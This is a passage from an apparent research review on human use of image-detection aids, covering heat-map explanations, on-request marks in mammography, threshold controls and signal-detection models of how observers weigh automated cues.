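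No map beat the random one on an earlier version of the team's detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. This is weak evidence against the maps, because the score of a detector that almost always answers "real" can hardly fall. With a better detector, 12 of the 15 methods beat the random map on 200 edited photographs, and 8 did on 60 fully generated ones. The three variants of Grad-CAM did not beat it on either set, nor did the centre blob or the edge map. Grad-CAM's failure may be partly because it was designed for convolutional networks and this detector is a transformer.

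Even a pass in this test is provisional. When the researchers checked the earlier version of the detector by replacing areas with an average colour instead of blurring them, one family of methods went from an apparent advantage to a disadvantage.

### Tests of whether a map finds the target

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. They tested seven kinds of explanation map on chest X-rays with ten types of finding, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others did the same independently to show how well radiologists agree.

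Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its maps overlapped with the reference outlines about 24% less than the second group's outlines did, and 76% less for lung lesions. The maps were worst for small findings and complicated shapes, and they often merged several findings into one large area. But on two types of finding, the maps matched the reference better than the radiologists did.

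The heat maps could be poor even when the classifier was accurate. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the classifier had an AUC of about 0.97, but the brightest point of the map lay on the device in only about 36% of cases. The mapping method may be at fault, or the classifier may have recognised the devices from something else in the picture. The results could not show which explanation was right.

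These errors carry over to boxes drawn from such maps. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest area of each Grad-CAM map where values were at least 15% of the map's maximum. By a public competition's standard, the result was wrong for 56.5% of the photographs. That figure includes the 30.4% that the network misclassified, so the box was wrong for about 38% of the photographs the network classified correctly.

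A map can also pass one kind of test and fail the other. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, one fast method passed the blurring test on both sets of photographs but matched the edited areas worse than a random map did. The edge map, which doesn't use the detector, had its brightest point inside the edited area in 65% of photographs, compared with 60.5% for occlusion.

### Effects on accuracy

Explanation maps alone have not made people more accurate in the experiments that measured their effect separately. Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, asked four radiologists to judge 200 masses on mammograms, 99 of them malignant. BI-RADS 4 is the category for findings suspicious enough to justify a biopsy. The radiologists judged each mass unaided, then saw an occlusion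 map, and then saw the classifier's verdict with its stated certainty.

The radiologists' accuracy was 75.0% unaided, 75.3% with the heat map, and 77.8% with the map plus the classifier's verdict and certainty. Only the last condition was significantly better than working unaided (p = 0.045). The classifier alone was right about 73% of the time, so the radiologists did better with it than either did alone. The experimenters cropped the images around each mass, so the study tested how well radiologists judged masses, not how well they found them.

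Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant received three of 21 examinations and decided whether there was a fracture or other abnormality. They answered for each image first without help and again after seeing a heat map. After each examination's last image, they saw the classifier's diagnosis with a percentage and answered once more. The classifier was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations because the researchers deliberately chose one that did poorly on these images.

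The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage:

| Participants and classifier's diagnosis | Unaided | After the heat map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all examinations | 52.2 | 52.8 | 60.6 |
| Students, classifier right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Students, classifier wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Qualified, classifier right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Qualified, classifier wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

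The heat map made almost no difference overall. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after the heat map and rose again after the diagnosis. The paper reports a fall from 62.7% to 58.5% in one place and from about 66% to 58% in another.

The gain after the diagnosis is less certain than it appears in the table. Participants saw the diagnosis only after viewing every image of the examination, and viewing them all could itself have helped. Viewing conditions were also poor, as 43% of participants used a mobile phone and 3% a diagnostic workstation. Unaided accuracy was close to chance, so a radiologist at a proper screen might have gained less from the same percentage.

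### Effects on trust

Trust in the AI fell in the radiography experiment while accuracy rose. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students' average trust dropped from 4.1 to 3.4, and the qualified radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2. Rainey and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some of the errors. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, so part of the change may reflect who stayed to the end.

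In the mammography experiment, all four radiologists said the classifier's prediction and its certainty were relevant to their trust. They found the heat maps unintuitive at first, because the maps mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists looked for distortion and asymmetry. They grew more comfortable with the maps, and three of the four came to value them as a check on the algorithm. They also reported that a certainty of 70 to 80% with a plausible map led them to revise a decision.

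That habit works only if the percentage is accurate. The percentage was the network's classification score, and such scores tend to be too high. The classifier in the radiography study gave one of its wrong diagnoses a score of 99.3%.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation. A local explanation points to an area of the image, and a global one shows similar images from earlier cases. The 220 participating physicians included 132 radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant that performed about as well as experts.

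The kind of explanation affected the physicians' accuracy and their trust in the advice, even when they were unaware of the effect. Asking observers whether an explanation influenced them is therefore a poor way to evaluate a display. The assistant was simulated, so its local explanations did not have to reflect how a real network reached its answer. They resemble the binary marks of earlier sections more than a Grad-CAM map, and the result mainly concerns the effect of marking a location.

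### Acceptance of wrong advice

Rainey and colleagues found that when the classifier was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers, though neither change was statistically significant. More than half of the students' loss, and most of the radiographers', occurred after they saw the heat map but before they saw the wrong diagnosis. A heat map can apparently mislead people even without a diagnosis, perhaps because any bright area looks like a suspected fracture.

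Students also reported changing their minds more often than the qualified radiographers did, in 23.5% of cases against 14.3% after the heat map and 32.7% against 19.3% after the diagnosis. This willingness helped them when the classifier was right, but less than the diagnosis helped the radiographers.

The four radiologists in the mammography study changed about 5% of their answers, roughly 85 in total, and about 64% of the changes were correct. In around 13 cases, a radiologist changed a correct "malignant" to "benign". Of the changes made after seeing only the heat map, 55% were wrong. That doesn't fit the slight rise in accuracy from 75.0% to 75.3%, because on a yes-or-no question every change either corrects an error or creates one. Perhaps the 55% is an average over readers who made different numbers of changes. Either way, changes made after seeing only the map seem to have been right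 no more often than chance.

### Finding out what a classifier has learned

The best argument for explanation maps is that they can reveal when a classifier gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but classified only 82% of a separate test set correctly. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors.

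The cause was the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same. The retrained network was right on 90% of a more balanced test set, but this is hard to compare with the original network's score because the test sets differed.

The network's developers noticed this problem. They already knew that its results were disappointing, and they could look for a pattern across many maps and count the men and women in the training pictures. An analyst at work sees one map for one photograph and has to decide quickly whether it makes sense. Neither the radiography study nor the mammography study measured how often participants noticed that a map highlighted the wrong place.

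A heat map helps an analyst reject a "truck" label that the classifier based on a puddle or a caption in the corner of the picture, but not one based on an object that resembles a truck. If the classifier mistakes a shed for a truck, a faithful map will be bright on the shed, which is where the analyst would expect it to be bright.

Other faults are not confined to one part of the picture. The first detector in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, which the team later repaired, seemed to separate real from generated photographs almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999 out of 1. But it had learned to recognise file format, which differed between the real and generated photographs. The researchers discovered this when they converted the generated photographs to the format of the real ones and the figure fell to 0.7254. A heat map would have been little help, because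 the format's compression affects the whole picture.

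## Marks shown only when the observer asks

An on-request display shows the software's finding and score only for a place the observer points at, or nothing if the software has no finding there. This lets the observer first look at the image without prompts, which a heat map shown from the start does not allow.

### Clicking on a suspicious place

Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, built a display for breast screening that marked regions only on request. A commercial detector searched each mammogram in advance and stored every region that scored above a threshold. If the reader clicked on a place with a stored region, the workstation outlined the region in a colour between yellow for a low rating and red for a high one, and added a number. Nothing appeared elsewhere in the image, and readers could not display all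 the regions at once.

The number was harder to interpret than the colour. According to the caption of one example, a score close to zero meant a high probability of cancer, while readers rated their own findings from 0 to 100, so the two scales apparently ran in opposite directions.

Because most stored regions would stay hidden, the researchers could use a low threshold. It produced an average of two false regions per normal image, compared with about 0.5 in ordinary mammography software that marks masses. A threshold of 0.30 would work the same way in the second farm photograph. An analyst who clicked on the shed would see 0.58, and one who clicked on the pond would see nothing. The truck under the trees, at 0.49, would stay unmarked until somebody clicked on it.

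### A test on cancers that screening had missed

Samulski and colleagues tested the display with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who had learned to read mammograms. They used 120 mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. Forty contained a malignant mass that the original readers had missed but that was visible in retrospect, and the rest were free of cancer. Each participant read every mammogram twice, once with the display and once without. They read half of the mammograms with the display first and half without it first, so practice and memory should have affected both conditions about equally.

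Readers marked suspicious places and rated each one. The researchers then calculated the share of cancers that each reader located correctly, averaged over all cut-offs at which that reader would recall at most 10% of the healthy women. A reader could not improve on this measure simply by recalling more women. The last column shows what would have happened if a formula had averaged the reader's rating of each reported place with the detector's:

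| Readers | Without the display | With the display | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain of 9.7 percentage points, or about four more of the 40 cancers, was statistically significant (p = 0.012). Most of it came from the non-radiologists. The radiologists gained 4.4 points, or roughly two cancers, and one of them did worse with the display (25.7%) than without it (30.2%). The formula would have improved every reader's result. This suggests that some readers did not make good use of the information in the scores, though the overall difference between the display and the formula was not significant.

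Average reading time hardly changed, at 84.7 seconds per case without the display and 85.9 with it. Individual readers differed widely, with one non-radiologist slowing from 84 to 112 seconds and another speeding up from 84 to 68. The radiologists took 2.8 seconds longer on average, a small but statistically significant increase.

An earlier trial by the same group supports this finding. In *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses* (Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues, 2008), six people read 60 mammograms, 20 of them with subtle cancers that screening had missed, and the trial found a significant improvement.

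### On-request marks compared with ordinary prompts

Neither trial included a group that saw ordinary marks. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse and colleagues, 2013) compared ordinary marks, or prompts, with marks shown on request. Nine screening radiologists and three residents each read 200 examinations twice, once with each display. Eighty of the examinations contained cancer, and screening had found 63 of these and missed 17. In the session with prompts, readers recorded their findings before the marks appeared and again afterwards, and the first findings served as the unaided result.

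The study again measured how well readers located cancers at low false-alarm rates, this time up to 20%. The average score was 0.57 unaided, unchanged with prompts, and 0.62 with the on-request display. The significance test in the abstract (p = 0.009) compares the on-request display with unaided reading, so it does not by itself show that the display was better than prompts.

The two displays differed in other ways besides whether the reader had to ask. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the prompts were plain outlines, while the on-request marks came with a suspiciousness score. The experiments with coloured rings found a modest benefit from graded marks that were visible throughout, so the score alone could explain part of the gain. The prompts also appeared after readers had settled on an answer, which they may have been reluctant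 to change, while the on-request marks were available as they made up their minds. A clean test would need one display with scored marks that are always visible and another with unscored marks shown only on request.

The two displays may also have differed in a third way, the detector's threshold. AuntMinnieEurope reports that readers had a sensitivity of 84% (67 of 80 cases) with prompts and 91% (73 of 80) with the on-request display. But whole-number counts out of 80 look more like the detector's own sensitivity at two thresholds than an average over 12 readers. If so, the on-request display used the lower threshold.

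Health Imaging reports that the effect varied widely among the 12 readers. The more experienced readers did better unaided and gained little or nothing from the display. The radiologists in the 2010 study also gained less than the non-radiologists, though they scored no higher unaided.

### Why asking first may protect judgment

The observer must notice a place before clicking on it. A reader who already finds a mass suspicious can compare the score with that impression, whereas a reader led to it by a box already knows that the software has marked it. Hupse and colleagues thought that disagreement between the score and the reader was useful. When the score did not fit a reader's interpretation, the reader paid more attention, which may have led to a better decision.

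The display also hides many false marks. Of the 587 regions stored in the 2010 study, only 41 were on a cancer. The average reader opened 305 regions and never saw half of the 546 false ones. About 33 of the opened regions were on a cancer, a positive predictive value of about 11%, compared with 7% for all stored regions.

The amount of filtering depends on the reader's habits. One radiologist opened 176 regions, the fewest of any reader. Another radiologist opened 444, and one non-radiologist opened 500, or 85% of those available. A reader who clicks on everything sees almost the same marks as on an ordinary display, but with more work.

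The false marks that remain when marks appear only on request may be the hardest to reject. An analyst who clicks on a shed probably does so because it looks like a truck, and the detector may have scored it 0.58 for the same reason. The score then seems to be independent confirmation when it is not. Neither Samulski and colleagues nor Hupse and colleagues reported separately how often readers accepted false regions they had opened, so the studies do not directly measure reflexive acceptance.

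A blank response to a click can also mislead readers. Samulski and colleagues note that in ordinary use of mammography software, instructions strongly discourage readers from dismissing a finding because the software has not marked it. An on-request display encourages them to do so, because they click to check a suspicion. The detector in Samulski's study had no region at about 20% of the visible cancer locations, so a reader who clicked on one of these saw the same blank as on healthy tissue. Showing a score wherever the reader clicks would at least distinguish a score just below the threshold for marking from one close to zero. The commercial mammography program Transpara partly does this, according to *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*. If a reader clicks on a lesion that the software has not marked, it draws a circle and gives a score of 0 or between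 27 and 95, which suggests that it shows any score below 27 as 0.

### Targets that nobody asks about

An on-request display can correct a wrong judgment about a place that the observer considered, but it cannot reveal a target that the observer never noticed. Its value therefore depends on why people miss targets. Suppose two analysts each find 45 of 100 targets:

| | Targets noticed | Noticed targets reported | Targets found | Most the display could add |
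|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who misjudges | 90 | 50% | 45 | 45 |
| Analyst who overlooks | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |

Perfect advice on every noticed target would double the first analyst's result and barely change the second's. An ordinary box could help the second analyst much more than that advice would.

The 2010 experiment mostly measured errors of judgment. In one example, seven of the nine readers located the cancer in both sessions but rated it as much more suspicious with the display. On average, readers neither opened nor reported 5 of 41 correct regions (12%), and Samulski and colleagues conclude that oversights were uncommon. This agrees with the 1990 study of chest X-rays, in which radiologists had looked for a long time at most of the tumours they missed.

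The conclusion may not hold in routine screening, however. The readers knew that roughly one in three of the mammograms was abnormal, and had instructions to mark at least one finding in every case that wasn't obviously normal. The original screeners, who missed all 40 cancers, had no such encouragement to look for something suspicious. The count also leaves out the cancers that the detector missed. On the other hand, readers may have looked at some of the five regions and dismissed them without clicking, so 12% could overstate how often they overlooked marked cancers.

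Hupse and colleagues used mostly cancers that screening had found, so their result is even weaker evidence about targets that people overlook. Overlooking is probably a bigger problem in large aerial photographs, which have no familiar anatomy.

Samulski and colleagues suggest showing the most suspicious unopened regions as ordinary prompts once the reader has finished. The software would have to be selective, because the average reader in their study left about 274 false regions unopened along with the 5 overlooked correct ones. If all of these appeared at the end, fewer than 2% would be correct, and readers would probably learn to dismiss them. A high threshold would remove many of the false regions but could also remove the subtle cancers that this second stage is meant to catch.

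### Optional marks in recent studies

In more recent studies, observers could choose when help appeared, but each request usually covered the whole image. In Gommers, Verboom and colleagues' *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without software. The software assigned each examination to a risk category, which served as a likelihood alarm, and offered region markers with confidence scores that readers could activate.

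*Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study, reports that the average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the software and that reading time did not differ significantly (29.4 seconds unaided, 30.8 with the software). Radiologists tended to cover more of the breast before activating the markers and then concentrated on the marked regions. Overall, though, they fixated on 9.5% of the breast area with the software and 11.1% without it. Making the markers optional did not prevent a narrower search, perhaps because a reassuring risk category led readers to finish sooner.

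The researchers also used the eye tracker to separate three kinds of miss: search errors, in which the reader never looks at the lesion; recognition errors, in which the reader looks only briefly; and decision errors, in which the reader looks for longer but still dismisses it. None of these changed significantly. The experiment had no condition in which the markers were always visible, so it cannot show whether requiring readers to activate them made a difference. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), the team was running further studies on whether to show the information immediately or on request.

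Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, compared showing the software's output on request with showing it all the time. Eight radiology residents rated the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays, giving each of six lung zones 0 to 3 points. They rated 50 X-rays without the software, 50 with a button that revealed its ratings, confidence values and explanation map, and 50 with all of these always visible. The residents pressed the button in 70% of cases.

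Residents made significantly fewer errors with either the button or the permanent display than when working alone. Agreement between them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 alone, 0.79 with the button and 0.81 with the permanent display. The button had no clear benefit when the software was wrong. When the software's total was off by more than three points, the residents' average error was 2.88 points with the button and 2.75 with the permanent display. With only eight residents and different X-rays in each condition, the study could have missed a small benefit.

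A button for the whole image is also a weak safeguard, because a resident can press it before looking at the lungs. The residents preferred to see the software's ratings after forming their own. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* similarly wanted to form their own impression before switching on a heat map. The interviews did not test whether people would keep to that order under time pressure.

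### Thresholds that the user can move

Software can also let the observer move the threshold. In the second farm photograph, an analyst could search with the slider at 0.50, then lower it to 0.30 and check the two new boxes, one around the truck under the trees and one around the hay bales. This can reveal a target the analyst has overlooked, which clicking on single places does not. The analyst can also learn a box's score from the threshold at which it disappears, which is 0.58 for the box around the shed.

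An analyst who suspects the hay bales can lower the slider until a box appears around them and then treat the box as confirmation. Moving the slider also changes the positive predictive value of the marks, although the boxes look the same.

Evidence on how people use threshold controls comes mainly from outside image search, and it suggests that they seldom want them. *DeepLens* (2023) describes a tool for finding texts that differ from a language model's training data. Only two participants tried to move its threshold, and both returned to the default. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people used software that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Four wanted a higher threshold, one wanted a lower one and three were satisfied, yet six of the eight opposed a slider. Those who wanted a higher threshold complained that deleting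 false marks took longer than adding missed ones by hand. The study recommends two or three tested presets instead.

*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes a method that could be used to set presets for chest X-rays. For each type of finding, software plots the share of abnormalities the detector would catch against the share of patients who would trigger an alert, then calculates separate thresholds for outpatients and inpatients. A hospital could offer these thresholds as named settings, so that radiologists would choose between known rates of misses and alerts instead of guessing at a number. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people searching images find more targets with presets or a slider than with a fixed threshold.

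## How observers combine a cue with their own judgment

An analyst who clicks on a shed and gets a detector score of 0.58 has two pieces of evidence about it, its appearance and the score. Experimenters can use signal detection theory to calculate the best possible performance from combining the two, then measure how far people fall below it.

### The best possible combination

Suppose the analyst and the detector each have a d′ of 1.5. If half the objects are targets, each is right about 77% of the time. Suppose also that the detector shows its evidence on the same scale as the analyst's own impression, and the analyst adds the two. The average total for targets is then 3.0 above the average for non-targets, twice the distance for either source alone. The random errors partly cancel, so the spread of the totals grows only by a factor of √2, about 1.41. Dividing 3.0 by 1.41 gives a combined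 d′ of about 2.12, which is the same as

√(1.5² + 1.5²)

The analyst is now right about 86% of the time.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017) explain in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that the square root of the sum of the squared d′s is also the limit on combined d′ for two sources of unequal quality, which the observer reaches by weighting each source in proportion to its d′. Rough weights do nearly as well. Sources with d′s of 2 and 3 give a combined d′ of 3.61 with ideal weights and 3.54 with equal ones.

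The rule assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and that the two sources make independent errors. Real detectors and observers probably make some of the same errors, and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the limit from 2.12 to 1.73.

The rule also assumes that the detector passes on all its evidence. If it gives only a yes-or-no mark, the limit is about 1.95, even with independent errors. A plain box can therefore give nearly three quarters of the improvement that an exact score can, so the benefit of grading is hard to detect in an experiment.

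### How far a cue should move the criterion

An analyst who sees only a box can still use it well by accepting weaker visual evidence where there is a mark and requiring stronger evidence where there is none. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a 2025 study of diagnostic aids, gives the ideal shift. If p is the probability of a target after the cue, d′ is the observer's own, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, then

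criterion = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

| Probability of a target after the cue | Ideal criterion, observer with d′ of 1.5 | Ideal criterion, observer with d′ of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.06 | 1.53 |
| 15% | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.92 | −0.46 |
| 95% | −1.96 | −0.98 |

Observers should shift their criterion further for a stronger cue, though less if they are better at the task themselves. Grading matters because it lets them shift further for a mark scored 95% than for one scored 80%.

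The 15% row corresponds to the marks in the example of 1,000 tiles, where targets were rare. A mark there should lower the weaker observer's criterion from 3.06 to 1.16, which is still strict. With that criterion, the observer would reject about two thirds of the correct marks while making the fewest errors possible. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal criterion would drop to about −0.4 and the observer would accept 87% of the correct marks. A radiologist who dismisses a correct mark may therefore be weighing it properly but underestimating the harm of a miss.

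### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 study compared people with these limits. In three experiments, 113 people recruited at an Australian university looked at squares of random blue and orange dots and decided which colour dominated, with the dominant colour making up about 52% of the dots. Just before each picture, an aid with a d′ of 3, which was right 93% of the time, displayed its verdict. In two of the experiments the verdict included a number for its strength, such as "Orange 2.14", and in the other it was only a colour. Participants knew how often the aid was right and learned after each answer whether they had answered correctly.

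The observers were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid's answer on every picture.

Bartlett and McCarley calculated the d′ that each of several strategies would produce. The table shows how far each prediction lay above or below what participants achieved, with the three experiments combined:

| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
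|---|---|
| Add both sources with ideal weights | +1.00 |
| Add both sources with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion by the ideal amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is better | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | −0.27 |

A form of probability matching, in which people follow the aid in 93% of disagreements, came closest to participants' results. But participants probably weren't doing this, because it would have shifted their criterion much further towards the aid's verdict than it actually moved. A model in which people shift their criterion too little fitted better. Its average criterion was −0.54 after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue", about half the ideal values of −1.19 and 1.19.

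Another model fitted the 2017 data equally well. In it, each person defers to the aid at random in a fixed share of disagreements, and these shares are spread evenly across people from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the timid criterion shift because it seems unlikely that people have no common tendency. The difference matters for display design because people who shift their criterion still overrule the aid when their own evidence is strong, while people who defer at a fixed rate accept wrong advice just as often when the picture clearly contradicts it.

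People did worse still in a task closer to image search. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for knives in X-ray pictures of bags with a 93%-reliable aid that gave a yes-or-no verdict in text. They performed most like someone who settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. Performance was similar across three experiments that varied the prevalence of knives, participants' uncertainty about the target, and whether the verdict came before or after the picture. Looking first did not by itself make people better at using the aid, which is a reason for caution about on-request marks. But the verdict covered the whole bag, so the experiments provide little evidence about marks at single places.

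People also waste more of an aid's value when the aid is better. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), describes an experiment with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Performance was near the ideal only with the 60% aid. For an observer with a d′ of 2.2, that aid can raise d′ only to about 2.26, so ignoring it makes almost no difference. A 96% aid could raise it to about 4.1. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports the same pattern in 127 people, who also fell furthest from the ideal when the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance on the aid enough when it was better or when they needed it more.

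### Numbers, odds and words

In the 2017 study, the aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 when it gave a strength and by 0.55 when it gave only a colour, so participants apparently ignored the strength. About 70% of this aid's verdicts have a strength above 1, and those are right 99% of the time. Someone who followed the simple rule of copying those verdicts and judging the remaining pictures alone would have been right nearly 95% of the time.

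Perhaps "2.14" meant nothing to people who had never seen the scale. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested this with the same dot pictures and another aid that was right 93% of the time. In two experiments, the aid gave its verdict with a raw strength, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third, it gave its confidence in words, alone or with a visual scale.

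These formats express the same evidence, but readers need to know more to interpret some than others. For an aid with a d′ of 3, a raw strength of 1.22 corresponds to odds of 39 to 1, or a confidence of 97.5% when both colours are equally common. Only someone who knows how the aid's evidence is distributed could convert 1.22 to either figure. A percentage needs no conversion, so if the raw scale had been the obstacle, showing a percentage should have removed it.

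Performance was similar with every cue format and matched some of the least efficient strategies for combining a cue with one's own judgment. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format of such an aid's cues is unlikely to improve its use dramatically. This conclusion is more limited than the paper's title suggests, which is sensible because a small improvement would be hard to see in this task. For the confidence-coded markers on the farm photograph, the result suggests that replacing "58%" with a word or a bar would probably not help analysts weigh the score much better.

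### Why grading helps in some experiments

Other experiments did find a benefit from grading, including those with coloured rings around six patches and those with graded alarms in the simulated chemical plant. One likely reason is that their cues covered several places. Someone judging a single picture needs to know the strength of the verdict only when they disagree with it, which happens on about a fifth of the pictures if the person is right 84% of the time and the aid 93%. When several places are marked, grades also show which to look at first, and the observer can use this ranking without calculation. In the plant, grades helped people decide what to check and what to leave while they did arithmetic. The dot task, by contrast, involved no searching and no second task.

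Graded cues for individual locations don't always help. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment by Fletcher and others in which people judged simulated sonar returns. Rings showed how likely each return was to be a target, but did not seem to improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

The stimuli differ too. No single spot makes a picture 52% orange, so a participant who disagrees with the aid has nothing to re-examine, while a person looking at a shed can check for wheels. Format also made a difference in a study by Neyedli and others, described by Du and colleagues, in which participants had to identify soldiers whose identities were uncertain. The display showed the aid's reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh, either integrated with the other information or separate from it. Participants discriminated better and relied on the aid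 more appropriately with the integrated and mesh versions. This is the clearest conflict with the 2019 result, and it suggests that where a confidence value sits on the screen may matter more than whether it is a number or a word.

Training could explain part of the difference, though practice alone evidently doesn't. Participants in the 2017 study had 50 practice pictures with the aid and feedback on each, but they didn't learn to use the strength of its verdicts. Nobody taught them a rule such as copying its verdict whenever the strength was above 1.

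The experiments also had limited power. The 2017 study compared graded and plain verdicts across separate groups of about 36 people. The estimated difference was 0.07 in favour of the plain verdict, but the interval ran from 0.41 in its favour to 0.27 in favour of the graded one. Ideal use of the strengths could have added at most about 0.31 to ideal use of the plain verdicts, so the comparison can't rule out that participants got most of the possible benefit from grading. The stronger evidence against this is that participants with graded verdicts did not reach the level that ideal use of a plain verdict allows. Small differences are easier to find in the ring experiments, where each observer saw every format.

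### Which probability to tell the observer

A display can also state how reliable the detector is overall. Du and colleagues compared three ways of stating this with 60 university students. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while a detector searched four drone photographs for a person and sounded an alarm if it found one. They could see only one task at a time, so they lost points on the joystick task by checking the photographs. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and a person was present in 30% of them. Every participant used both a weaker detector (d′ of 1.5) and a stronger one (d′ of 3).

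One group learned how often the detector was right overall, one learned its predictive values, and one learned its hit rate and its correct rejection rate. The last two columns give the average points per trial, out of 15:

| What participants learned | Figures for the weaker detector | No-alarm trials accepted without checking, weaker / stronger detector | Points, weaker detector | Points, stronger detector |
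|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Predictive values | 54% of alarms and 92% of silences correct | 84% / 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

The group with hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Its members checked the photographs more often than they needed to, which hurt their performance on the joystick task. Detection accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

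Du and colleagues treat acceptance rates of 84% and 91% as close to ideal because 92% and 97% of silences were correct. That reasoning is doubtful because it assumes that probability matching is the best policy. The point totals are better evidence, and they support the advice not to present hit and correct rejection rates alone. Medical tests usually come with these rates, and a reader can easily mistake an 87% hit rate for an 87% chance that an alarm is right. Predictive values avoid this mistake as long as the prevalence stays the same.

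### Observers of different ability

The ideal rule implies that a detector helps a weak observer more than a strong one. A detector with a d′ of 2 raises one observer's d′ from 1 to 2.24, but another's from 3 to only 3.61. Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019) looked for this difference in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*. Their 120 participants searched computer-generated outdoor scenes, each with 20 people in it, for up to three who were armed. A neural network drew red boxes around people it classed as armed and blue boxes around those it classed as unarmed. Participants worked for two 20-minute sessions, with boxes in both, one or neither.

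The researchers then divided participants by whether their hit rate in the first session was above or below the detector's. For small targets, the average d′ was:

| | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Observers with higher hit rates | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Observers with lower hit rates | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Detector alone | 2.78 | |

Both stronger and weaker observers gave fewer false alarms with the boxes. The stronger observers with boxes did better than the detector, but the weaker ones did worse than it even with them. Only the weaker observers became faster, so they got through more scenes. Participants with boxes tended to look at a target by their third eye movement.

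The weaker group did not gain more in d′, contrary to the ideal rule. The increases in both groups are also uncertain, because comparisons between separate groups in the second session found no significant change in d′. The division by ability is rough and partly reflects patience, since the weaker observers spent about 9 seconds per scene with boxes and the stronger ones about 14.

The estimate of the stronger group's inefficiency depends on the correlation between its errors and the detector's, which nobody tested. If the errors were independent, observers with a d′ of 2.84 using a detector with a d′ of 2.78 could have reached almost 4.0, far above the 3.13 they achieved. If the correlation was 0.5, the limit was about 3.2, and the group came close to it. The same correlation gives the weaker group a limit of about 3.0, so its 2.62 would still be a real shortfall.

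### Telling useful acceptance from reflexive acceptance

Suppose two observers each judge 200 places, first alone and then with marks, half of which are wrong:

| | Both observers, alone | Observer who weighs the marks | Observer who accepts by reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called targets, of 100 correctly marked places | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Called targets, of 100 falsely marked places | 30 | 35 | 77 |
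| Changes from wrong to right | | 20 | 20 |
| Changes from right to wrong | | 5 | 47 |
| Right answers, of 200 | 140 | 155 | 113 |

The reflexive observer gives in to the mark in two thirds of disagreements, whether the mark is right or wrong. The other observer gives in to 20 of 30 correct marks but only 5 of 70 false ones. Both give in to correct marks at the same rate, so an experiment without false marks could not tell them apart.

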